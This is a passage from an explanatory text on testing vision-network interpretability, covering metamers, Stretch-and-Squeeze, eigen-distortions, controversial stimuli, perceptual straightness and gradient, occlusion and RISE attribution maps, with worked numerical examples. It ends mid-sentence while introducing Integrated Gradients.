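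Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a network's dog score is 1 + r₁ + r₂, where two duplicate units both have activation 4 for dogs, and its cat score is always 3. Removing either unit lowers the dog score from 9 to 5, so the answer is still "dog", but removing both lowers it to 1 and changes the answer to "cat". A researcher who removed one unit at a time and counted changed answers would conclude that neither mattered. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives redundancy as a reason why ablating single units can mislead, and cites tests on groups of units that found selectivity beneficial. The problem is probably common with SAEs, which often split one human concept among several features. Measuring scores as well as answers would catch the duplicates here, but not a backup that becomes active only when the first unit is silent.

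### From an effect to a label

Even a large, specific effect does not establish what a unit represents. If a network has learned to treat grass as evidence of dogs, removing its grass unit will lower the dog score on photographs of dogs on grass, just as removing a dog unit would. To tell the two apart, the researcher again needs pictures in which dogs and grass vary independently.

Steering can reveal more about a feature's content because it shows what later layers use the feature as evidence for. If raising a feature shifts CLIP's predictions toward "dragon", later layers use it as evidence of dragons, whatever its exemplars look like. But a feature could pass Joseph and colleagues' test by shifting predictions equally toward the unrelated words "carrot" and "organization".

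In vision transformers, a feature's exemplars can suggest the wrong label because attention moves information between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) estimated which patches cause a CLIP feature to activate and added them to a blank image in order of influence. The feature's activation recovered much faster than when the patches where it was most active were added first. A label based on the patches where a feature is most active may therefore be wrong, and ablating the feature would not reveal the mistake, because the output changes by the same amount whatever the label.

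## Testing invariance with images a network cannot tell apart

Ablation and steering don't show which changes to a picture leave a feature's activation the same, and controlled pictures can test only the changes a researcher has thought of. Researchers can discover other invariances with metamers, which are stimuli that differ physically but that an observer cannot tell apart. The idea comes from research on colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye reduces every mixture to the responses of three types of sensor. As Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) recount in *MAME*, metamers helped to reveal that colour vision relies on these three types.

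### Matching a layer's activations

A model metamer is an image synthesised to produce the same activations at one stage of a network as a given natural image. Suppose a stage has a single unit that adds the brightness of two pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The pictures (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give 4, so they are metamers for this stage, as are (2, 2), (4, 0) and every other pair that adds up to 4. Now suppose the stage has a second unit, which subtracts the second pixel from the first and replaces a negative result with zero. Metamers have to match on every unit in the stage, and this one gives 2 for (3, 1) but 0 for (1, 3), so the two pictures are no longer metamers.

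Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, synthesise metamers by gradient descent on the pixels. This works like feature visualization, except that each step reduces a mismatch instead of raising an activation:

1. Record the activations A of a natural image at the chosen stage.
2. Start from faint random noise on a grey background.
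3. Record the noise image's activations A′ and compute the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeat for 24,000 steps.

In the one-unit example, suppose the natural image is (3, 1) and the noise is (0.6, 0.4). Both pixels affect the sum equally, so gradient descent brightens them equally until it reaches (2.1, 1.9). The sum is now 4, as in the natural image, but the pixels still differ by 0.2, as they did in the noise, instead of by 2. Gradient descent isn't driven to change anything that doesn't affect the stage's activations, so noise can remain wherever the stage is invariant.

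The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it met two conditions. On each of three measures, it had to match its original better than random pairs of training images match each other, judged against a million such pairs. The network also had to put the metamer in the same category as the original.

In a feedforward network, each stage receives only the output of the stage before. Once (3, 1) and (1, 3) have both been summed to 4, no later stage can recover the difference. Images that match exactly at one stage therefore match at every later stage, so the set of metamers can grow from stage to stage but never shrink. Earlier stages may still respond differently to these images. In some networks, connections that bypass a stage could carry the missing information forward, so Feather and colleagues used only stages where all the paths come together.

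### Can people recognise the metamers?

If a network had the same invariances as human object recognition, a metamer of a dog photograph would still look like a dog to people, though perhaps not like the same photograph. Feather and colleagues tested this with 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dog, chair and airplane. People saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise. They then clicked on the icon for one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

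The researchers tested ten standard networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets, with just over 20 people for each group. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs. People recognised fewer metamers from deeper stages and were close to chance at the last ones, even though the networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern. The correlations between matched activations were generally close to 1, and the small differences in match didn't predict which metamers people recognised, so poor matching doesn't explain the drop in recognition. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result with sounds.

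In the classical test for colour, people judge whether two lights look identical, but Feather and colleagues test only whether people can name the object in an image. People can tell two photographs of a dog apart by a stray leaf or a shadow, which object recognition doesn't need. A network trained only to classify can discard such details without misclassifying anything, so requiring the images to look identical to people would be too strict. Networks that failed the easier test would also fail the stricter one, because a person who sees only noise in a metamer could tell it from the photograph.

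A failure affects every feature at the stage. If a noise pattern produces nearly the same unit activations as a photograph of a dog, directions and sparse features computed from those units will usually have similar values for both images too. None of these can be specific to dogs across all possible images. They may still represent dogs, because if a feature's content depends on its function, a dog feature that is active for noise may be misrepresenting the noise, as the dog unit misrepresented the fox. Feather and colleagues point out that networks often agree with people about natural images but diverge from them on unusual ones, especially images derived from the network itself.

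Passing the test proves little on its own, because a network that copied its input would pass, with the original as its only metamer. The failures may also have little to do with recognition. The brain may represent an object's pose separately from its identity instead of discarding it, so that a person can ignore the pose when naming the object and still use it for other tasks. Feather and colleagues suggest that networks trained on several tasks might also learn to represent the two separately.

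### What training changes

Feather and colleagues found the same problem in four self-supervised networks, so labels are not its cause. These networks learn without labels by producing similar activations for different crops or variants of the same image. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the final stage. Training networks on stylised images, which makes them rely less on texture and more on shape, did not help either.

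In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters the images at each step to make the network misclassify them, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks were easier to recognise than those from standard networks. Training with random alterations of the same size didn't produce this benefit. People still recognised metamers from late layers less well than photographs in every case. The results also look better than they are because people had only 16 categories to choose from, and they can sometimes pick the right one from a badly distorted image.

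Penalties on unnatural images, like those used in feature visualization, can also make metamers more recognisable. When Feather and colleagues added a total variation penalty while generating metamers for a standard network, recognition improved, though less than with adversarial training, and the metamers tended to match the original activations less closely. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from one early stage met the conditions for a good match. The penalty also defeats the purpose of the test, because it makes the images more natural without changing the network's invariances.

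A penalty can also bias the result in the other direction. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether later layers have human-like invariances. It introduces a penalty that leads to matched images which make any network appear to share very little invariance with people, and it recommends comparing networks without a penalty.

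### Robustness, brain scores and other networks

Across 26 vision networks, resistance to adversarial examples had a correlation of 0.73 with how recognisable the networks' metamers were, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Feather and colleagues also compared two variants of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. One blurs its activations before downsampling them, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and was trained with noise added to the filters' responses. The two were about equally robust, but metamers from the blurring network were much easier to recognise, mainly at intermediate stages.

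These results make sense because correcting a network's errors on adversarial examples doesn't necessarily make its metamers recognizable to people. Adversarial examples show that changes people don't notice can alter the network's output, whereas unrecognizable metamers show that changes that don't affect the network's response can alter people's answers.

A network's success at predicting brain activity also did not reliably indicate whether people could recognize its metamers. The first five networks Feather and colleagues tested included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict responses in the primate visual cortex. Across 26 networks, the correlations between benchmark scores and human recognition of the metamers were modest at best, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

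When Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks, those networks' classifications were a much better predictor of human recognition. The metamers they classified correctly were largely those that people recognised. Many of the invariances therefore seem to be peculiar to one network and unnecessary for object recognition. Adversarial training appears to remove some of them. People might have peculiar invariances too, but nobody can test this without access to the brain's full activity. Several changes to networks did reduce theirs, however, so a recognition system doesn't need so many.

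Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, therefore match several networks at once. Their algorithm cycles through the networks, adjusting the image to suit each one for a few steps at a time. When they matched the networks 80% of the way through, a set of four convolutional networks produced recognisable metamers, while single networks did not. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also did well. A set of ordinary vision transformers failed, and a set of adversarially trained ones produced natural-looking images that scored low on recognition. Lukas and colleagues evaluated the images using only networks and image-quality formulas, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

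The two-pixel example shows why such results need careful interpretation. If one network computes the sum of the pixels and another computes the first pixel plus twice the second, only the picture (3, 1) gives 4 and 5. Matching both networks removes the invariances specific to each, but also every metamer except the original. Lukas and colleagues describe the metamers from adversarially trained sets as nearly precise reconstructions of the photographs. People would probably recognise such images, but this would be little evidence that the networks share any human invariance.

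### The invariances of a single unit

A metamer matches a whole stage, so it can't show what an individual unit is invariant to. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, synthesise a batch of images that all activate one unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. The algorithm maximises

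sum of activations + α · naturalness + λ · smallest distance between any two images

where α and λ are weights, a separate model of natural images scores the naturalness, and the distance is the difference between two images' activations in the preceding layer.

Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. A model of such a cell may respond slightly more to one position of the bands, while staying above 80% of its maximum at every position. Ordinary feature visualization will tend to find only the position with the strongest response and miss the invariance.

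The formula uses the smallest distance between images because an average can hide duplicates. Suppose a batch has four images of stripes, with each image's position measured as an angle around a cycle. The average distance between pairs is 120° whether two images are at 0° and two at 180°, or the four are at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The smallest distance is 0° in the first batch and 90° in the second, so only the smallest distance favours the batch that covers the whole cycle.

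Cadena and colleagues applied the method to all 256 units in an early layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Allowing the average activation to fall by up to 10% increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and for some units a hundredfold. Units in a network with random weights were much less invariant, so training must have produced most of the invariance. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position or orientation of the lines. Another responded to circular shapes of various colours and sizes in the lower half of its receptive field. The corresponding layers of ResNet50 were far less invariant to position.

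A stage can preserve information that its individual units discard, so these results are compatible with those of Feather and colleagues, whose metamers for early stages closely resembled the original photographs. In the two-pixel example, one unit is invariant to swapping the pixels and the other to brightening both equally, but for (3, 1) the two activations together determine the picture.

### Stretching one stage while holding a unit steady

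Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, look for the most extreme changes that a unit tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts with a reference image and tries to move the activations at an earlier stage as far as possible from those of the reference (the stretch) while keeping a chosen unit's activation the same (the squeeze). The earlier stage can be the pixels themselves. For the adding unit and the reference (3, 1), stretching the pixels gives (0, 4), the furthest picture with a sum of 4. Gradient descent from noise gave (2.1, 1.9), which is much closer to the reference.

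The method uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust 4,096 numbers, which a generator trained on natural images turns into a picture. It doesn't use gradients, so researchers could also use it on neurons in an animal. When the targets were category units in the last layer of ResNet50, stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. The method keeps the activation only approximately the same. In the first test, on an adversarially trained ResNet50, the activation fell by an average of 34%, although most of the images still activated the unit about as strongly as the best natural images do.

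Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories after seeing each for 50 milliseconds. People recognised images from the adversarially trained network better than those from the standard one. For the adversarially trained network, recognition declined as the stretched stage moved deeper. For the standard network, late-layer images were easiest to recognise, which seems to be the opposite of what Feather and colleagues found with metamers.

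Tausani and colleagues compared the two kinds of image using 12 other networks as observers, six standard and six adversarially trained, rather than people. The table shows how often these networks chose the right category. Guessing would give 8.3%.

| Source network and stage | Metamers, standard observers | Metamers, adversarially trained observers | Stretch-and-Squeeze, standard observers | Stretch-and-Squeeze, adversarially trained observers |
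|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 99.9% | 98.9% | 39.7% | 22.4% |
| Standard, middle layer | 93.9% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| Standard, late layer | 31.0% | 12.1% | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained, pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| Adversarially trained, middle layer | 99.7% | 98.5% | 72.2% | 85.7% |
| Adversarially trained, late layer | 99.4% | 99.0% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

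On Stretch-and-Squeeze images, the adversarially trained observers followed human performance closely, but only some of the standard observers did. The columns for the adversarially trained observers are therefore the better guide to what people would probably see.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two methods treat the layer an image is named after in opposite ways. To make a late-layer metamer, the algorithm holds the late layer fixed and leaves the pixels free, so they can remain noise. To make a late-layer Stretch-and-Squeeze image, the algorithm pushes the late layer away from the reference and holds only the category unit steady. The late layer depends largely on properties such as pose, so those properties change, but a cup seen from another angle is still recognisable as a cup. The image with stretched pixels is a closer counterpart to the late-layer metamer, because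 both methods then leave the pixels free and hold something late in the network steady. Observers did poorly on both of these kinds of image when they were made from the standard network.

Stretch-and-Squeeze is also limited to images its generator can make, and Tausani and colleagues think this pushes its images strongly towards natural ones. This may explain why its late-layer images look better than metamers made from noise without this restriction. It can't explain the differences between stages, because all stages used the same generator.

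The published distances also suggest that the standard network's late-layer metamers in this comparison may have been poorly matched to their originals. A good metamer should be close to 0 units from its original in that layer, but these were on average 357 units away, almost as far as two photographs of the same category are from each other (385). For the adversarially trained network, metamers were 8 units from their originals, and photographs of the same category were 239 units apart. This doesn't affect the original experiment by Feather and colleagues, which had its own conditions for a match.

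In tests judged only by networks, the training method and architecture also affected how easily the images were recognised. When adversarial training instead limited the largest change to any pixel, similarly trained observers recognised the resulting images equally well or better as the stretched stage moved deeper. For two vision transformers, images with stretched pixels were hard to recognise, while those from middle and late layers were easier and similar to each other.

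### Starting from human judgments

Two experiments from 2026 again used the stricter test of whether people can see any difference. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they looked at a scene. During a five-second pause, an image generator made a new version from DINOv2 features that were detailed only where the person had looked and blurred elsewhere. The person then saw either the original or the new version for 200 milliseconds and said whether it was the same scene.

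The 45 participants gave many of their "same" answers to generated scenes. When the generator used a viewer's own eye movements, similarity in high-level features best predicted a "same" answer. But participants relied on memory and a brief glimpse, so they might easily tell the same two pictures apart side by side. The generated scenes are also not model metamers, because the generator doesn't try to reproduce all of a network's activations. The experiment mainly shows what people remember of a scene, described in terms of network features.

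Kamao and colleagues used a network only to choose the directions in which to change a photograph, and used people's answers to determine how far to change it. For three stages of an adversarially trained ResNet50, they computed how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. These values record which patterns occur together but not where. The researchers then used 1,000 photographs to extract directions along which the values vary independently, and chose three directions per stage.

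Eight people looked at a central point while three pictures appeared one after another to the side. The first two were the original and a changed version, in random order, and people said which of the two the third repeated. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and one wrong answer made it larger. This procedure settles on the size of change at which people are right about 70.7% of the time, because the chance of two correct answers in a row is then 0.707², or one half.

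Changes along the early-stage directions had to be much larger than changes along the later-stage ones before people noticed them. With the pictures 4° from the central point, the average threshold was 50.7 for the first stage, 0.51 for the middle one and 0.17 for the last, where 1 is the typical variation among photographs. These numbers are hard to compare directly because the directions account for different shares of the variation at each stage, but four measures of how much the images themselves had changed showed the same overall trend. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less aligned with human vision than its later processing.

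Feather and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with early stages passing their test and late stages failing. They tested whether people can still recognise an image after changes that do not affect a stage's response, whereas Kamao and colleagues tested whether people notice changes that do affect it. An early stage preserves nearly everything in the image, so it can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Kamao and colleagues' result also comes from a single network, and they caution that directions estimated from many photographs may suit the early stages less well if people's sensitivity there depends more on the particular image.

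## Testing discrimination with the smallest changes a network registers

In psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on the stimulus, a detection threshold is the smallest change that an observer can reliably notice, for example by picking out which of two pictures has changed with 75% accuracy. Kamao and colleagues measured such thresholds in people. A network seems to have no such threshold, because the same picture always gives the same activations and even a minute change to one pixel will usually alter some activation slightly. Researchers therefore assume that the activations are noisy and ask how small a change could be detected by an ideal observer, who sees only the noisy activations and makes the best possible use of them.

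### Sensitivity and the Fisher information matrix

Suppose each unit's noise is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. How well the observer can tell two pictures apart depends on d′, the distance between their activations divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With a d′ of 1, an ideal observer picks out the changed picture about 76% of the time, so 1 is a convenient value for the threshold.

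For small changes, d′ depends on the Jacobian J, a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each pixel. Each row is the gradient of one unit's activation. A change e to the picture alters the activations by approximately Je. The Fisher information matrix at a picture s is

I = E[∇ log p(r | s) · ∇ log p(r | s)ᵀ]

where p(r | s) is the probability of the noisy activations r given s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and E is the average over the noise. With the noise described above, this simplifies to I = JᵀJ. The sensitivity to the change e is then

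d(e) = √(eᵀIe)

which is the length of Je and therefore the d′ for that change. In any direction, the threshold is 1 divided by the sensitivity to a change of length 1. The matrix also limits how precisely anyone could estimate the picture from the noisy activations, as *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) explains for colour vision.

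A hypothetical network, A, has two input pixels and two units. One unit's activation is 3 times the brightness of the left pixel, and the other's is 0.5 times the brightness of the right pixel. J has 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and I has 9 and 0.25. The thresholds are 1/3 and 2, so the observer can detect a much smaller change in the left pixel than in the right. In a second network, B, J has 1 and 1.5 on its diagonal.

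| Network | Sensitivity, left pixel | Sensitivity, right pixel | Threshold, left | Threshold, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2/3 |

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, measure the difference between two networks, for a pair of changes u and v, as

|log(d_A(u) / d_A(v)) − log(d_B(u) / d_B(v))|

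With u on the left pixel and v on the right, this is |log 6 − log(2/3)| = log 9, or about 2.2. Multiplying all of B's activations by ten would not change the result, because the measure compares only relative sensitivities.

### Eigen-distortions

Among changes of length 1, network A is most sensitive to a change in the left pixel and least sensitive to one in the right. These two directions are eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix, meaning the matrix stretches or shrinks them without turning them. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) call the most and least noticeable changes eigen-distortions in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, and test whether people find them as easy or hard to see as the network's sensitivity predicts. If human thresholds were proportional to A's, people would need a change six times as large on the right as on the left.

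For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the Fisher matrix would have more than 22 billion entries, but a computer can multiply an image by the matrix without storing it. The algorithm starts with random noise, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales the result and repeats. In the example, without rescaling, (1, 1) becomes (9, 0.25) and then (81, 0.0625), so the change is soon almost entirely in the left pixel. To find the least noticeable change, the algorithm subtracts the largest eigenvalue from each diagonal entry, which leaves 0 and −8.75, and repeats the process.

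Berardino and colleagues used six photographs. On each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and said which looked more distorted. From 120 trials at different distortion strengths, the researchers estimated the observer's threshold, the strength at which the observer was right 75% of the time. A model's score was the average logarithm of the ratio between the human thresholds for the distortions it predicted would be least and most noticeable. A high score means that people easily saw the change the model was most sensitive to and had trouble seeing the one it was least sensitive to, but it doesn't measure whether the ratio was as large as the model predicted.

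The first experiment compared six layers of VGG16, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects, with ten human observers. Early layers predicted human sensitivity better than later ones. With later layers, people found it easier to see the changes a layer was most sensitive to, but generally also easier to see the changes it hardly registered. Part of the reason may be that the last layer tested has fewer outputs than the picture has pixels, so its sensitivity to some changes has to be zero. In the same way, the unit described earlier that added two pixels could not register one pixel getting brighter while the other got darker by the same amount.

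The second experiment compared models trained to predict people's ratings of distorted pictures. On ratings not used in training, a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters reached a correlation of 0.86, a reweighted VGG16 reached 0.84, and a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, reached 0.82 with only 12 parameters. In tests with 19 observers, however, the 12-parameter model's eigen-distortions were clearly the best predictors, while those of the other two models did somewhat worse than those of VGG16's early layers. Testing each model with distortions chosen from its own predictions therefore revealed failures that the correlations had missed.

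Kamao and colleagues found that the early stages were less human-like than the later ones, but they tested an adversarially trained ResNet50. They also tested directions in which photographs typically vary, whereas Berardino and colleagues tested the extreme directions for a single photograph. Neither result necessarily applies to convolutional networks in general.

### Distortions that separate models

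Two models can have the same eigen-distortions and still differ in other directions. Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, therefore look for the changes that make the ratio of the two models' sensitivities largest and smallest. These changes are called generalised eigen-distortions. For networks A and B, they are again changes to the left and right pixels, with ratios of 3/1 = 3 and 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. A person sees the original and both changed versions and says which change is more noticeable. The answer "left" favours A, because B predicts "right".

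This saves a lot of time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that measuring one person's thresholds in full for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels would take about 10,000 hours. But a single trial shows only which change is easier to see, not by how much. If B's sensitivities were 2 and 1, both networks would predict "left", yet the rule would still count that answer in favour of A. Measuring both thresholds would avoid this problem.

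Zhou and colleagues trained two small networks to reproduce handwritten digits, one with a penalty that favours sparse weights and one with a penalty that favours smooth weights. The networks made similar errors, but in trials with 200 digits, two participants' answers favoured the sparse network 78% and 80% of the time.

Comparing ten models would take 20 eigen-distortions per picture, or 90 generalised ones, two for each pair of models. Feather and colleagues use only two, which they call principal distortions. They choose u and v so that log(d(u)/d(v)) varies as much as possible across the models. This value is 1.8 for A and −0.4 for B, and it would be 0 for a third network equally sensitive to both pixels. A person's thresholds for the same two changes give a value on the same scale, and the model with the nearest value is the best match.

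In one experiment, they applied the method to layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, using 100 photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in textured, high-contrast parts of the image, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth parts, such as areas of a single colour. The difference persisted when they retrained each network from three random starts. It also didn't depend on where the object was. When they blurred either the object or its background, AlexNet's distortion moved to whichever part was still sharp. A vision transformer and a newer convolutional network differed too, and the distortion to which the transformer was more sensitive showed a grid with cells the size of its patches.

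Feather and colleagues added versions of AlexNet and ResNet50 trained on stylised images to favour shape. This training made little difference, and the principal distortions still separated the models by architecture. When adversarially trained versions were added, the distortions separated the models by training instead. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges. This is consistent with the metamer experiments, where adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise and training on stylised images did not.

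The paper compares its distortions with human sight only by visual inspection. For each of four models of early vision, including the one that performed best in tests by Berardino and colleagues, the researchers scaled the two distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both, then looked at whether both were visible. They judged the most complex and the simplest models to be closest to human vision. But Berardino and colleagues' measurements showed that the simplest was the least accurate of the four, so visual inspection is a poor substitute for measured thresholds.

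### Controversial stimuli

The three methods so far test changes near the threshold. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead synthesise images that two networks confidently put in different categories, and let people decide between them. For networks A and B and the categories "cat" and "horse", gradient ascent from random noise maximises the smallest of four numbers:

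min{p_A(cat), 1 − p_A(horse), p_B(horse), 1 − p_B(cat)}

Suppose network A gives "cat" 0.95 and "horse" 0.1, while network B gives "horse" 0.8 and "cat" 0.3. Subtracting 0.1 and 0.3 from 1 gives 0.9 and 0.7. The image's score is the smallest of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.7, just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. If an image has a high score, at least one network must disagree with people about what it shows, and both do if people see neither animal.

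In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. In the second, 60 people did the same for the ten categories of CIFAR-10. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people. The network whose answers correlated best with human ratings of digits has a separate model of what each digit looks like and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. On CIFAR-10, the network that best matched human ratings was a classifier that had also learned how likely an image is. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may work partly in this way.

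Their evidence for this is mixed. On CIFAR-10's controversial images alone, the best network was not significantly better than two adversarially trained ones. On ordinary digits, standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the network that performed best overall. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

More recent evidence also weakens the case for adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust networks with 60 participants and 1,008 controversial images, which were made by a generator and showed object-like shapes. No network agreed with people significantly more often than chance, although people's answers were highly predictable from one another's. If the score counts only the two targeted categories, each answer that matches one network counts against the other,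 so the four could not all have beaten chance. Even so, a network that categorised images as people do should have beaten it.

The approach also works for internal layers. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) chose sets of faces for which the layers of six models predicted different patterns of similarity, and asked people how different the faces looked. The early layers of different models made similar predictions for random faces, but for the chosen sets, the predictions of each model's layers were clearly distinct from those of every other model's.

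### Perceptual straightness

Straightness concerns whether successive changes point the same way, whereas a threshold concerns the size of a change. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are a layer's activations for the frames of a video, the curvature is the average angle between successive steps, such as x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. Suppose a bright dot moves across three pixels, giving the frames (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The steps are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the angle between them is 120°. A unit that represents the dot's position would output 0, 1 and 2, a straight path with 0° curvature.

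Experiments on how well people tell frames apart suggest that natural videos follow a straighter path in human perception than in pixels. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, found that standard object-recognition networks make the path more curved than in pixels, while most adversarially trained ones make it straighter. Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like Representational Straightening of Natural Movies in Robust Feedforward Neural Networks*, also found straightening in robust networks that had never been trained on videos. Vision transformers with standard training did not straighten videos, nor did networks built to withstand blur and other corruptions. Networks that label every region of a scene increased the curvature even after adversarial training, as expected given that their output has to follow every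 movement.

Some researchers now use straightness as a training goal or a measure of quality. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) reports that its self-supervised network, CroBo, has lower curvature than DINOv2 on a standard set of videos. However, low curvature alone is weak evidence of human-like vision, because the unit that represents the dot's position gives a perfectly straight path but does not distinguish a dot from a square.

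### One picture, one kind of noise, one layer

A Fisher matrix describes sensitivity only to very small changes in one picture. Suppose a unit's activation is max(0, x − 2), where x is a pixel's brightness. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, so the predicted threshold is infinite. Yet brightening the pixel by 2 raises the activation to 1, which the ideal observer would detect. Gradients may also mislead when researchers fit a network to recorded neurons. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) found that the Fisher matrices of such networks gave meaningful features only for the less expressive networks.

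The results also depend on the assumed noise. In general, I = JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ describes the noise's variance in each unit and its correlation between units. If the noise in A's first unit had a standard deviation of 6 instead of 1, its sensitivity to the left pixel would be 3/6 = 0.5, and both thresholds would be 2, though the network would be the same.

The choice of noise can affect how well a model matches human colour discrimination. Zhou and colleagues compared two models of colour vision with the same average responses but different noise. One made errors for greens and yellows and the other for purples and reds, and a model that mixed the two kinds of noise did better than either. In recorded neurons, researchers can measure the noise. For one set of recordings, *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) correctly identified neurons' visual area 45.8% of the time when its sensitivities accounted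 for the measured noise, and 22.2% when they ignored it. A deterministic network has no noise to measure, so the researcher has to choose it.

These methods are more informative about a layer than about what a single feature represents. For a single feature, J has one row, the feature's gradient. The most noticeable distortion is therefore in the direction of the gradient, which is also the first step of feature visualization, and any change at right angles to it has an infinite predicted threshold. Straightness is also uninformative for a single feature, because one number can only keep changing in the same direction (0°) or reverse (180°).

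For one feature, it is more useful to choose a meaningful change, such as gradually darkening the spots on a bird's breast, and find the smallest amount that changes the feature's response. A low threshold is evidence that the feature is sensitive to spots in that photograph. But the feature may respond just as readily to a change in the grass behind the bird, so the researcher has to measure that threshold too before calling the feature a spot detector.

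## How attribution maps are computed and what theory says they can show

Like feature visualization, many attribution maps use gradients with respect to the input pixels, but usually they take the gradient of the network's score for one category instead of a feature's activation. Attribution methods define a pixel's importance to that score differently, and they can disagree even when the input has only two pixels.

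In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the main methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels. Both are 1, so the output is 1, but it would be 0 if either pixel were black.

### Gradients

The simplest map, often called a saliency map, is the gradient itself:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here φᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. For colour pictures, researchers usually take the absolute value of the gradient for each of the pixel's three colour channels and keep the largest. In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁ = 1, so the attributions are (1, 1). A variant called gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and also gives (1, 1).

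The gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Suppose a network's output is 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, where x is the brightness of one pixel. Darkening the pixel from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the output has levelled off there. A gradient-based saliency map would make this pixel look almost irrelevant.

Gradients in deep networks can differ greatly between nearly identical pictures. SmoothGrad reduces this variation by averaging the gradients of several copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by discarding negative values at each unit as it works backwards through the network, but the result is no longer the gradient of the network's output.

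### Hiding parts of the picture

Occlusion replaces a region with a neutral value, such as grey, and records how much the output falls:

φ = f(x) − f(x with the region replaced)

In the example, replacing either pixel with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives (1, 1). These attributions add up to 2, although the output is 1, because each pixel is credited with the whole output.

RISE hides many random parts of the picture and gives each pixel the average output of the versions in which it is visible:

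φᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ f(xₙ) · zᵢₙ / p

N is the number of versions of the image, and xₙ is one of them. zᵢₙ is 1 if pixel i is visible in that version and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that a pixel is visible. If hidden pixels are black and p is 0.5, the other pixel is visible in half of the versions that show pixel 1, so both pixels score 0.5. If p is 0.8, both score 0.8. RISE scores are average outputs, so they are mainly useful for comparing pixels.

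LIME also queries the network on altered pictures. It then fits a weighted sum of the visible parts to the outputs, giving more influence to pictures close to the original, and uses the weights as attributions.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Integrated Gradients compares the picture x with a baseline x′, an image chosen to represent missing information, such as an all-black one. It averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the picture and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel:

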